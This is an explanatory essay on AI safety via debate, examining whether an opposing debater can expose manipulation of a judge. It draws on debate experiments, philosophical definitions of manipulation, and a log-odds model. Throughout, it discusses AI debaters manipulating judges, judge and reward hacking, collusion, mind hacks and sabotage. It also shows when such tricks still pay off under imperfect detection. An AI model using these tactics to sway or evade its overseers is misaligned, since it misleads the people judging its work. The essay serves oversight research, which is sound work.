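# Whether an opponent in AI debate can expose manipulation of the judge

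## Debate between AIs and the claim that manipulation gets exposed

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Two AI debaters argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They reasoned that if only one debater can win, each has an incentive to find faults in what the other tells the judge.

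Debaters should have an incentive to expose manipulation as well as factual errors. Manipulation means influencing the judge's verdict by something other than reasons that bear on the question, such as an appeal to fear, a misleading frame, or excessive jargon. A judge who hears only one speaker may never notice it, but in a debate the opponent gains by pointing it out. Supporters of debate therefore hope that manipulation will be a losing strategy, even when the judge would have fallen for it alone.

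### Why people need help to judge

Companies train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's answers and further training makes answers like the favoured ones more likely. The method needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether people can perform or judge them. A person can show a robot arm how to pick up a block, and a system can learn that by imitation. Most people can't steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot did one, so a system can learn from their ratings. On harder tasks, people can't reliably judge the answer either. Even if it comes with an explanation, the explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be mistaken, in which case someone has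 to point out what is wrong with the objection, and so on.

Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives ordinary reasons why raters fail. People judge quickly and with bias, and they lack the knowledge that some questions require. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can take both medical and legal expertise. Other questions need more computation than a person can do. A system trained on such ratings may produce plausible wrong answers without intending to deceive, since it may have no notion of truth apart from what people rate as best. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute that Irving co-authored, describes how training for approval concentrates a system's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

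The remedy Irving and colleagues propose is easiest to see in the board game Go. A novice who looks at one move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can play the strongest reply, the first copy can answer that, and the two can continue until the game ends and the novice can count the final score. Debate is meant to make arguments easier to judge in the same way.

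### The game

The basic version for answering questions has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own probability of winning.

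Game theorists call a game with that last property zero-sum. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The system trains by self-play, repeatedly debating a copy of itself and adjusting towards whatever wins. Because the same network plays both sides, the debaters are about equally strong, and each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. Human time is expensive, so developers can train a separate model to predict the judges' verdicts and score most of the debates. After training, the user can skip the debate and take the opening answer from step 2, on the theory that a system trained this way will open with an answer it could defend.

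Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Play continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge might have felt sure after Bob's opening, before remembering the passport, and again after Alice's reply, before learning about the expedited service.

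The full case for Bali would be a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one branch of it. That branch is good evidence only if the debaters are strong. Alice is trying to win, so the objection she picks should be the most damaging one available, and if it fails, the others would probably have failed too. A debater who changes the subject is in effect conceding. If Alice had answered the case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

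Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem takes, gives this idea a precise form. Let H be the judge, a quick procedure that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if it accepts. A single unopposed speaker succeeds if there is some statement x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x) = 1. If Bob opposes her, Alice succeeds only if she has a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob makes, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play and a number of turns that grows only moderately with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking unopposed answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.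 They acknowledge that the proof assumes a judge with limited computing power who never makes a mistake. Nobody can manipulate such a judge, so the theorem doesn't show whether an opponent can expose manipulation.

### Consultancy, and what training for persuasion rewards

Measuring what the opponent contributes requires a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, which can teach a model to sound truthful when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

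In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played every role. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story that only the experts had read. They chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In consultancy, 52% of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, 46% of the errors happened because the honest debater missed an argument or passage that would have helped. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to miss less, and more skilled consultants to get better at obscuring evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also found that having an opponent helped. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain.

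Training makes manipulation worse when a system has no opponent, because a system rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer learns whatever works on that particular judge. Researchers call this judge hacking when it exploits the judge's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with a weaker AI model as judge, in which the reward of a system without an opponent kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. But in a debate, both systems are rewarded for convincing the judge, honestly or not, so adding an opponent removes the incentive to manipulate only if manipulation loses more verdicts than it wins.

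### The claim of 2018

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that self-play will approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, and that in every such equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can while looking for anything the other missed. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they offer some evidence for it.

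In one example of debate, Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half the same way, and they continue until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, each declared a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time on pixels from the debate.

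Both cases favour the claim, but they are very different from a person listening to an argument. The judge gets a fact that no debater can falsify, and debaters cannot frighten or flatter an image classifier. The lies that succeeded also suggest that an opponent can refute only what he has the means to show. They clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only the bright pixels. An honest debater who wanted to rule out an 8 could not show the dark gap where the stroke should have been.

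Manipulation also includes more than lying. A debater can alarm a judge with true statements, or bury a weak point under accurate jargon. The argument covers such cases only if a debater can defeat a trick as well as a falsehood. Irving and colleagues propose telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has revealed it, even when the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. They also describe how this could fail. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rules, that should be enough for Alice to win, but the judge may go on believing the powerful point.

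Section 5.8 of their paper considers a more extreme danger, which they call a mind hack: a strong and hostile AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous by text alone. They doubt that a single short sentence could do it, so they would keep the debaters' statements short. An attack would then take several turns, and Bob would get to speak in between. Then, they write, "Bob can win by pointing out the malicious attempt". This is the plainest form of the claim that exposure works, where exposure means telling the judge that the opponent is using a manipulative tactic, and which one. The support for the claim is weak, because short statements give Bob a chance to speak but don't give the judge a reason to believe him.

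In the talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) sketched a debate in which Bob says that Alice gave her answer only because she is trying to take over the world, and the human judge asks whether Bob has any evidence. Irving would prefer Bob to point to the malicious thought inside Alice's network. He thought this would require combining debate with tools for reading the internal workings of AI systems, and he described the details as unclear.

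Debaters also have to retain the skill of exposing manipulation. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to point out, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. They hope that at equilibrium nobody attempts a mind hack, but they also want debate to be able to correct a sudden large lapse. If debaters stayed honest throughout training, the ability to correct such a lapse would go untested.

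They acknowledge the danger in a heading that reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They keep the game adversarial and rely on Alice to point out the flaws in Bob's arguments. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would require a prior definition of honesty, which no one has, and two debaters with a shared interest could collude on lies that sound consistent. Beth Barnes, who had run trials of debate with human players at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) in an interview that arguments which people wrongly find convincing were "definitely a problem". She suggested that debaters might argue over whether a claim relied on "a dubious persuasive strategy", and that separate monitors could watch for anything suspicious.

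### Strong judges and weak ones

Irving and Askell's list of what a debater may say includes reasons for an answer, rebuttals, subtleties the judge might miss, and biases that might mislead the judge. In their account, whether pointing out a bias helps depends on the judge. They imagine a biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater reveals the bias, and think that debates before such a judge could come out unbiased. They also imagine a judge with so much confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, that no argument against a misleading source would persuade them. With that judge, the best strategy may be a malicious one.

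On this view, debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere between them. Irving said in a talk that with a weak judge, debate "gets nowhere or ends in disaster". He thought people seemed to be near the threshold, but called the threshold mostly an educated guess. Irving and Askell say that the threshold is only intuition, that the region between good and bad judges could be very wide, and that the threshold could differ from question to question.

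Some later evidence is hard to reconcile with a single scale of judge ability. Carro and colleagues tried debate on several AI judges, two of which began with nearly the same accuracy, about 85%. With debate, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. It is no clearer how human judges would fare. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, still lists systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

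For exposure to defeat manipulation, a debater must be less likely to win when it uses a manipulative tactic and an equally capable opponent tells the judge so than when it argues for the same answer without the tactic. If a trick raises a debater's chances from 50% to 65%, and they are still 55% after the opponent names it, the trick remains worth using and self-play would keep it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, but they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent answered the tricks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had formally tested debate only on images of digits, with a machine as judge. They proposed, as a hypothesis to test in experiments with human judges, that exposure defeats manipulation of people.

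## What counts as manipulating a judge

To test whether exposing manipulation defeats it, researchers need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary argument. The judge needs one too, because when one debater accuses the other of manipulation, the judge has to decide whether the accusation is right. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation precisely since the 1970s, and they still disagree about cases that could easily come up in a debate.

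### Four definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which changes someone's decision in a way they do not notice and could not easily notice. They imagine a man who loves martinis but thinks he should not drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of him. Other friends, who want him to stay sober, secretly arrange for him to come across accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain. Susser and colleagues count the articles as manipulation and the martinis as temptation, because the man could see what the first group was doing and take it into account.

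On this account, successfully exposing a trick ends the manipulation almost by definition, because the judge can then weigh the trick like anything else. But the trick may still win the debate for the debater who used it. A judge who knows that Bob chose a story to upset them may still be upset by it and vote for Bob.

Critics object that much manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as examples. The targets usually know exactly what the manipulator is trying to get and how.

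In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. The attempt need not be hidden. A guilt trip qualifies if it produces more guilt than the person's conduct deserves. Nagging is harder to fit in, because it can wear people down without giving them a false belief or an inappropriate feeling. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. This would cover frightening a judge into voting for an answer they believe is wrong.

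In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He points out that without "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he writes that no definition captures all of manipulation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as a form of trickery and illustrates it by telling the interviewer that he has two children and two dogs and will be dispirited if people dislike the book.

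Research on persuasion by AI often uses a definition by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
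3. It does so in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rational persuasion meets the first condition too, but it works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

These definitions differ on whether manipulation must be covert. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the view that it is but leave covertness out of their own definition, while *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) includes it. In a debate, the judge already knows that both speakers are trying to win, so they can hide only how a tactic works. Under a definition that required a hidden aim, almost nothing in a debate would count as manipulation.

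Definitions of manipulation also differ on whether it requires intent. Sunstein and Susser et al. require that the manipulator intend to influence the target, whereas El-Sayed et al. consider only the output's likely effect. El-Sayed et al.'s test suits AI debaters better. Self-play rewards whatever wins, so a debater may pick up a manipulative habit without planning to mislead, and a judge couldn't inspect such a plan even if it existed.

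### Persuasion, falsehood, error and length

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. A debater's speech can also mix the two, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular move is manipulative than whether a whole speech is.

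El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception, which instils false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. A false claim would be a reason if it were true, so an opponent in a debate only has to show that it is untrue and need not mention manipulation. If Bob instead frightens the judge with true statements, Alice has no false statement to correct and needs a different reply.

Bob can make the same false statement by mistake or as a lie, and Alice can correct it the same way in either case. The difference matters only if the judge penalizes Bob beyond the lost point, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei want judges to do for misleading behaviour. The judge must then decide whether Bob lied as well as whether he was wrong.

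An argument that is too long to check is harder to classify. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simplified debate in which the world is a list of features and each debater gets N turns to reveal the true value of one feature at a time. The truth wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because the honest debater can reveal them all, but with even one more, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether every component of a machine works. The debater who correctly answers yes has to show the judge every component, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If there are more than N components, the judge may well reach the wrong verdict even though nobody has manipulated them.

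In the same model, a debater can also deliberately use up an opponent's turns with only true statements. Say that a design fails if it has feature x, unless it also has feature y. Both features are unusual, so the judge gives neither much thought at first. The dishonest debater reveals that the design has x, and the judge's confidence in it collapses. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal that it also has y, which restores the judge's original confidence. If answering each objection takes several turns, the honest debater runs out of turns before reaching the main argument.

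A long exchange may come from a complicated question or from a debater who is stalling, and the judge may not be able to tell which. Obscure language raises a similar problem. El-Sayed and colleagues say that using technical terms the audience cannot understand is not rational persuasion, however sound the argument, and is closer to disguised manipulation. If Bob has padded his argument, Alice can restate it briefly and attack the short version, but she can't fairly call its length a trick if no short version exists.

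### What the opponent would have to show

For the purposes of debate, the most useful way to sort manipulative tactics is by what the opponent would have to show the judge.

**False or selective statements.** To expose these, the opponent has to supply the correct fact or the missing context. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because, they argue, lying does not benefit a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test the claim and penalise the liar. Sunstein gives an example of a selective statement, a campaign advertisement that quotes a rival accurately but out of context to make the rival look ridiculous and frightening. An opponent could fully answer such a quotation by supplying the rest of the passage, provided the judge can read it.

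To expose a misleading frame, the opponent has to show that another description of the same facts would lead the judge to a different decision. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both descriptions are true, so the opponent cannot refute either. It can only supply the other description and argue that the judge's decision should not depend on the wording.

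To expose an emotional appeal as manipulation, the opponent has to show that the emotion is out of proportion to the facts, or that the facts behind it do not bear on the question. El-Sayed and colleagues describe how fearmongers repeat minor dangers until they seem large, and present isolated incidents as trends. A judge can check whether an incident is part of a trend. But if the incident was as terrible as the debater said, the opponent can argue only about its relevance.

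**Style.** An opponent can easily point out that a speech is long, fluent or confident, but every speech has some length and tone. The opponent has to show that the style, not the content, is persuading the judge, and judges may not know which one is persuading them. It is also unclear how much of this counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who dress up for a job interview are trying to make an impression that gives little rational basis for judging them, yet it would be odd to call them manipulators.

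**Threats and promises.** Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters might bribe or coerce the judge, even with promises they can't keep or threats they can't carry out, as long as the judge believes them. The opponent can show that the debater broke the rules by quoting the words, because even a credible threat is no evidence about the question. To calm the judge, the opponent also has to show that the threat is empty. Susser and colleagues would call an open threat coercion, while El-Sayed and colleagues list threats among manipulative strategies, but the judge's problem is the same whichever term is used.

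**Influence the judge cannot notice.** One example is anchoring, the pull of the first number the judge hears. If the opponent accuses the debater of using such influence, the judge cannot confirm the accusation by introspection and, having heard the debate only once, has no other version to compare it with. The opponent would need evidence from outside the debate, such as the verdicts of other judges who heard the same arguments without the suspect feature.

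### Hard cases

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a drug should stay on the market, and Alice argues that it should.

Bob tells the judge, vividly and accurately, about a patient whom the drug killed. If manipulation must be hidden, this is not manipulation, since the judge can see why Bob is telling the story. By Noggle's standards, it depends on how common such deaths are. The judge's horror is appropriate if they are common, but if the drug kills one patient in a million, the judge is probably paying the story too much attention. Sunstein discusses a graphic public campaign against texting while driving, and a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples. He thinks it is debatable whether these appeal to deliberation, and that even if they do not, they are not necessarily manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues agree that emotions can properly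 inform a decision. Alice would do better to give the death rate than to accuse Bob of manipulating the judge.

Bob then says that the drug triples the risk of death from heart disease. This is true, but the risk rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein uses the same figures in an example of a health warning. He concludes that choosing the relative figure can count as mild manipulation, because people react far more strongly to hearing that the risk triples than to seeing the two numbers. He is more lenient about warnings that describe what people stand to lose instead of what they stand to gain, since people can still work out the overall effects. Bob's judge can't do this without knowing the original risk. Of the four cases, this is the easiest for Alice, because she only has to supply that number and doesn't need to accuse Bob of manipulation.

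Now suppose that the drug should stay on the market and that Alice's argument for it is sound. She presents it as certain, though she would privately put her chance of being right at 70%. El-Sayed and colleagues list false authority as a form of deception, and she has misrepresented how sure she is. But their third condition requires damage to the judge's decision, and her tone may not have caused any if the judge would have accepted the argument on its merits. It may not be manipulation on Sunstein's definition either, because a sound argument gives the judge plenty to deliberate about. To prove that Alice overstated her confidence, Bob would have to show what she privately believes, which the judge cannot see.

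If Bob persuaded the judge that Alice was bluffing, he would move the judge away from the right answer. Manipulation is a fault in how someone persuades, and it can lead people to good outcomes. Sunstein gives the example of a buyer who is manipulated into buying a car and then enjoys it. So even an accurate accusation of manipulation can make the verdict worse, if the debater with the right answer is the one manipulating the judge.

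Finally, Alice says that 2 patients in every 1,000 suffer a side effect, and avoids the published study's technical measure of risk because the judge would not understand it. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that rational persuasion has to suit its audience, and that fitting arguments to a person can even be a duty. But the simple wording may also make the risk sound smaller. Alice could say that she had to word the risk somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with a story about a man on a crowded subway car who shoves a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. Whether Alice manipulated the judge depends on why she chose the wording, and the judge can't see that either. Bob can restate the risk in other terms. If the judge's view does not change, Alice's wording did no harm. If it does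 change, the judge has learned that wording affects them, but not which wording is the better guide.

### When the accusation is itself in dispute

Supporters of debate think of exposing manipulation as pointing out something the judge missed. That fits the missing baseline and the quotation out of context. It fits the patient's story and Alice's choice of wording much less well, because the judge can know everything that was said and still not know whether it was manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation has no clear boundary. On Cohen's view, influences resemble the plainest cases of manipulation to varying degrees, depending on features such as how far they exploit a weakness or conceal how they work. A judge would then have to decide how much resemblance to allow.

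An AI system can mistake honest advice for manipulation even when it has no stake in the outcome. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, after talking them over with an AI adviser. For some participants, another model read the conversation and sent private warnings when it suspected manipulation. The warnings more than halved the success rate of advisers with a hidden goal. But advisers with no hidden goal also guided people to the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warnings. In the hiring task, the warning model too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated advice to seek the best expected return as potentially manipulative. A debater in its place would also have had an incentive to accuse, because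 a successful accusation could help it win.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the specific feature of an influence that seems wrong and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. In a debate, Alice would say that Bob gave the relative risk and left out the original risk, instead of calling him manipulative. Her accusation would then be substantiated, meaning that it points to something the judge can check. The advice helps only when there is something to check. When there is not, Kovařík and Carey consider holding a further debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this could be harder to judge than the original question.

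## The argument and its premises

Suppose Alice is honestly defending the right answer, while Bob is defending a wrong one and manipulating the judge. Six things must be true for Alice to defeat the manipulation by exposing it.

1. Alice notices the tactic. If she doesn't, it reaches the judge unopposed, just as it would in a consultancy.
2. She gains by pointing it out. If she doesn't, she will keep quiet about what she has noticed, and self-play will not train her to look for it.
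3. She can point it out in terms the judge can check. Otherwise the judge has only her word against Bob's.
4. The judge's verdict then stops reflecting the tactic. Otherwise the judge may accept the accusation and vote for Bob anyway.
5. The judge can tell true accusations from false ones. Otherwise Bob can accuse Alice as well, and training rewards whoever accuses more convincingly.
6. Once the tactic is gone, what remains does not systematically favour the wrong answer. If the judge already leans towards Bob's answer, Bob may not need a trick, and Alice will have nothing to expose.

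Whether Alice notices the tactic and whether she gains by saying so depend mostly on how developers train the debaters and score the debates. The other conditions depend on the judge and the kind of tactic. Some of these conditions need not be fully met. Exposure can work even if the judge is still partly swayed by Bob's tactic, provided the judge also marks Bob down for using it. A small model gives the minimum size of that penalty.

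### A model in log-odds

The model measures Alice's chance of winning in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of her probability of winning to her probability of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, and -1 about 27%.

The log-odds scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Kovařík and Carey use this in a version of their simplified debate in which every feature of the world is independent evidence for or against some claim. Revealing a feature shifts the judge's log-odds by ln[P(feature | claim true) / P(feature | claim false)], which is positive if the feature is more likely when the claim is true. The judge's final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus all the shifts. Their judge weighs evidence correctly, so extending the sum to manipulation requires the further assumption that tricks, accusations and penalties add up in the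 same way. This is a simplification, because a judge might take a first warning seriously and ignore a second.

The model has five quantities:

- *e* is the strength of Alice's evidence, which gives her log-odds of winning if Bob does not manipulate.
- *m* is what Bob's manipulation takes away from her if she does not answer it.
- *d* is the share of *m* that exposure restores, from 0 to 1.
- *b* is the extra penalty the judge imposes on Bob for having manipulated.
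- *c* is what the accusation costs Alice in words she could have spent on the question.

If Alice says nothing about the trick, her log-odds are e - m. If she exposes it, they are e - m + dm + b - c. Exposing it therefore raises her log-odds when dm + b > c.

Bob instead compares using a trick that is exposed with using no trick, which would leave Alice at e. The exposed trick makes him worse off only when b > (1 - d)m + c, meaning that the penalty exceeds the part of the trick's effect that remains after exposure plus what Alice loses by making the accusation.

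Take e = 1, m = 1.5 and c = 0.2. These values are illustrative, not measurements.

| What happens | d | b | Alice's log-odds | Alice wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob does not manipulate | | | 1.00 | 73% |
| Bob manipulates and Alice does not answer | | | -0.50 | 38% |
| Alice exposes him, with a weak effect and no penalty | 0.3 | 0 | -0.25 | 44% |
| Alice exposes him, with a strong effect and a small penalty | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 69% |
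| Alice exposes him, with a strong effect and a larger penalty | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 75% |

Alice gains by exposing Bob in each of the last three rows. Bob would win 27% of the time without manipulating the judge. When he manipulates, he wins 56% of the time in the first of those rows and 31% in the second. Manipulation leaves him worse off only in the last row, where the penalty of 0.6 exceeds the required 0.5. With a smaller penalty, self-play could settle into Bob always manipulating and Alice always exposing him. A researcher who checked only whether exposure helped Alice would miss this and conclude that debate was working.

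Alice gains by exposing the trick once b exceeds c - dm, but Bob gains by using it until b exceeds c - dm + m. The gap between these thresholds is always m, so a stronger trick widens the range of penalties at which Alice flags it and Bob uses it anyway.

Even if Alice's reply removes the whole effect of the trick (d = 1) and the judge imposes no penalty, she wins only 69% of the time, because she has used some of her words to discuss Bob's tactics. The trick then works as a way of stalling. In Kovařík and Carey's version of debate, each debater has a limited number of turns and uses the strongest available arguments, which suggests that an accusation displaces the weakest argument Alice would otherwise have had room for. That argument may be important in a short debate but is probably minor in a long one.

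The table also depends on Alice always catching Bob. Suppose she sometimes misses the trick, with d = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the values that deterred him. Bob wins 62% of the time when she misses it and 25% when she exposes it, compared with 27% if he doesn't manipulate the judge. Being exposed lowers his chance of winning by two percentage points, while going undetected raises it by 35. Manipulation therefore improves his chances overall unless Alice catches him about 95% of the time. Even if judges ruled against him every time she exposed him, she would have to catch him in more than 57% of debates to deter him.

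Bob has so little to lose because he would probably have lost anyway. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind has reason to start a risky fight, and they expect debaters to take risks too if only winning counts. Misleading the judge is one such risk. They suggest replacing the verdict with a graded score, to discourage risks that worsen a debater's average result. That would not stop Bob in this example, because his trick also improves his average result unless Alice almost always catches it.

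### Does the opponent notice?

The argument that Alice would notice manipulation assumes that the debaters are equally strong. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs debaters of roughly matched ability, since a much stronger one might lie in ways the other could not refute. Self-play provides matched debaters, and a network that has learned to produce a trick ought to be well placed to recognise it when a copy of itself uses it.

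They also propose letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers its network computed internally during earlier turns. During training, the system would treat those numbers as fixed, so a debater could not learn to shape its activations to mislead its opponent. They argue that this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Alice would know that Bob was lying, but she would still have to convince the judge.

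Reading Bob's activations helps Alice most when he has a plan for her to find. If he has only picked up a habit, such as burying weak points in jargon, his network may not represent the jargon as a trick, and Alice may find nothing. Because she runs on the same network, she is as capable as Bob but may also fail to recognize the jargon as a trick.

Equal strength between the debaters also does not help if a flaw is much harder to find than to hide. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that an AI system trained by debate was safe. Its example is a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research. One of the main problems it covers is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with a realistic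 amount of computation. Under the usual rules, a debater who cannot point to the flaw cannot win, so a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw.

Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt without finding the exact error. The method gives an answer only when small changes in the probabilities do not change the final result, a condition called stability.

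This deals with doubts about whether a claim is true, but manipulation often works through true claims. The estimator can give a probability of 1 to the statement that a drug killed a particular patient, and the judge may still give the death too much weight. Buhl and colleagues propose that the research system write a paper and that debaters then argue over questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. They concede that true but subtly misleading claims, or poor framings, might get through. Debating each step the system takes while preparing the paper would help somewhat, but errors that are harmless individually and damaging together might need a different method.

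They would also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of catching a trick, five debates would miss it about 3% of the time. But the debates are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one network tend to overlook the same things.

An opponent who notices manipulation also needs a turn in which to expose it. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater who is sure to have the last word can make much bolder claims. Choosing the order at random is fair to the debaters, but it does not protect the judge from a trick in the closing statement. They suggest testing a debate by swapping who speaks last. If the swap changes the result by much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

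### Does the opponent gain by saying so?

In a zero-sum debate, anything that makes Bob less likely to win makes Alice more likely to. Economists have asked when this kind of opposition gets rivals to reveal what each would like to hide. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) studies parties who try to influence a decision maker by supplying verifiable information. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is shrewd and knows both the subject and what the parties want, but it is not generally enough if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. However, the decision maker needs less knowledge and shrewdness if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

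*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the result that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Two debaters who defend different answers nearly meet that condition, because a fact that bears on the verdict will usually help one of them.

Competition alone does not guarantee that rivals reveal information. In one of their examples, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals which patients its own drug works for, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. So both stay silent, although each would have sold to 34% if both had revealed this.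 The result changes if each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works, because then each wants to do so. In a debate, Alice can talk about Bob's case as freely as about her own.

The economic results depend on two assumptions that a manipulator might break. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out anyone else with useless messages, so the worst a speaker can do is add nothing. This assumption fails for a judge with limited patience. The other assumption is that speakers would lose more by lying than they could gain. Under that condition, according to the economist Vaccari (2023), a decision maker can rely on well-informed rivals. Alice's claim that Bob left out the original risk meets the condition, since the judge can ask for the number. Her claim that Bob's tone is swaying the judge does not, because she would lose little by making it even if it were false.

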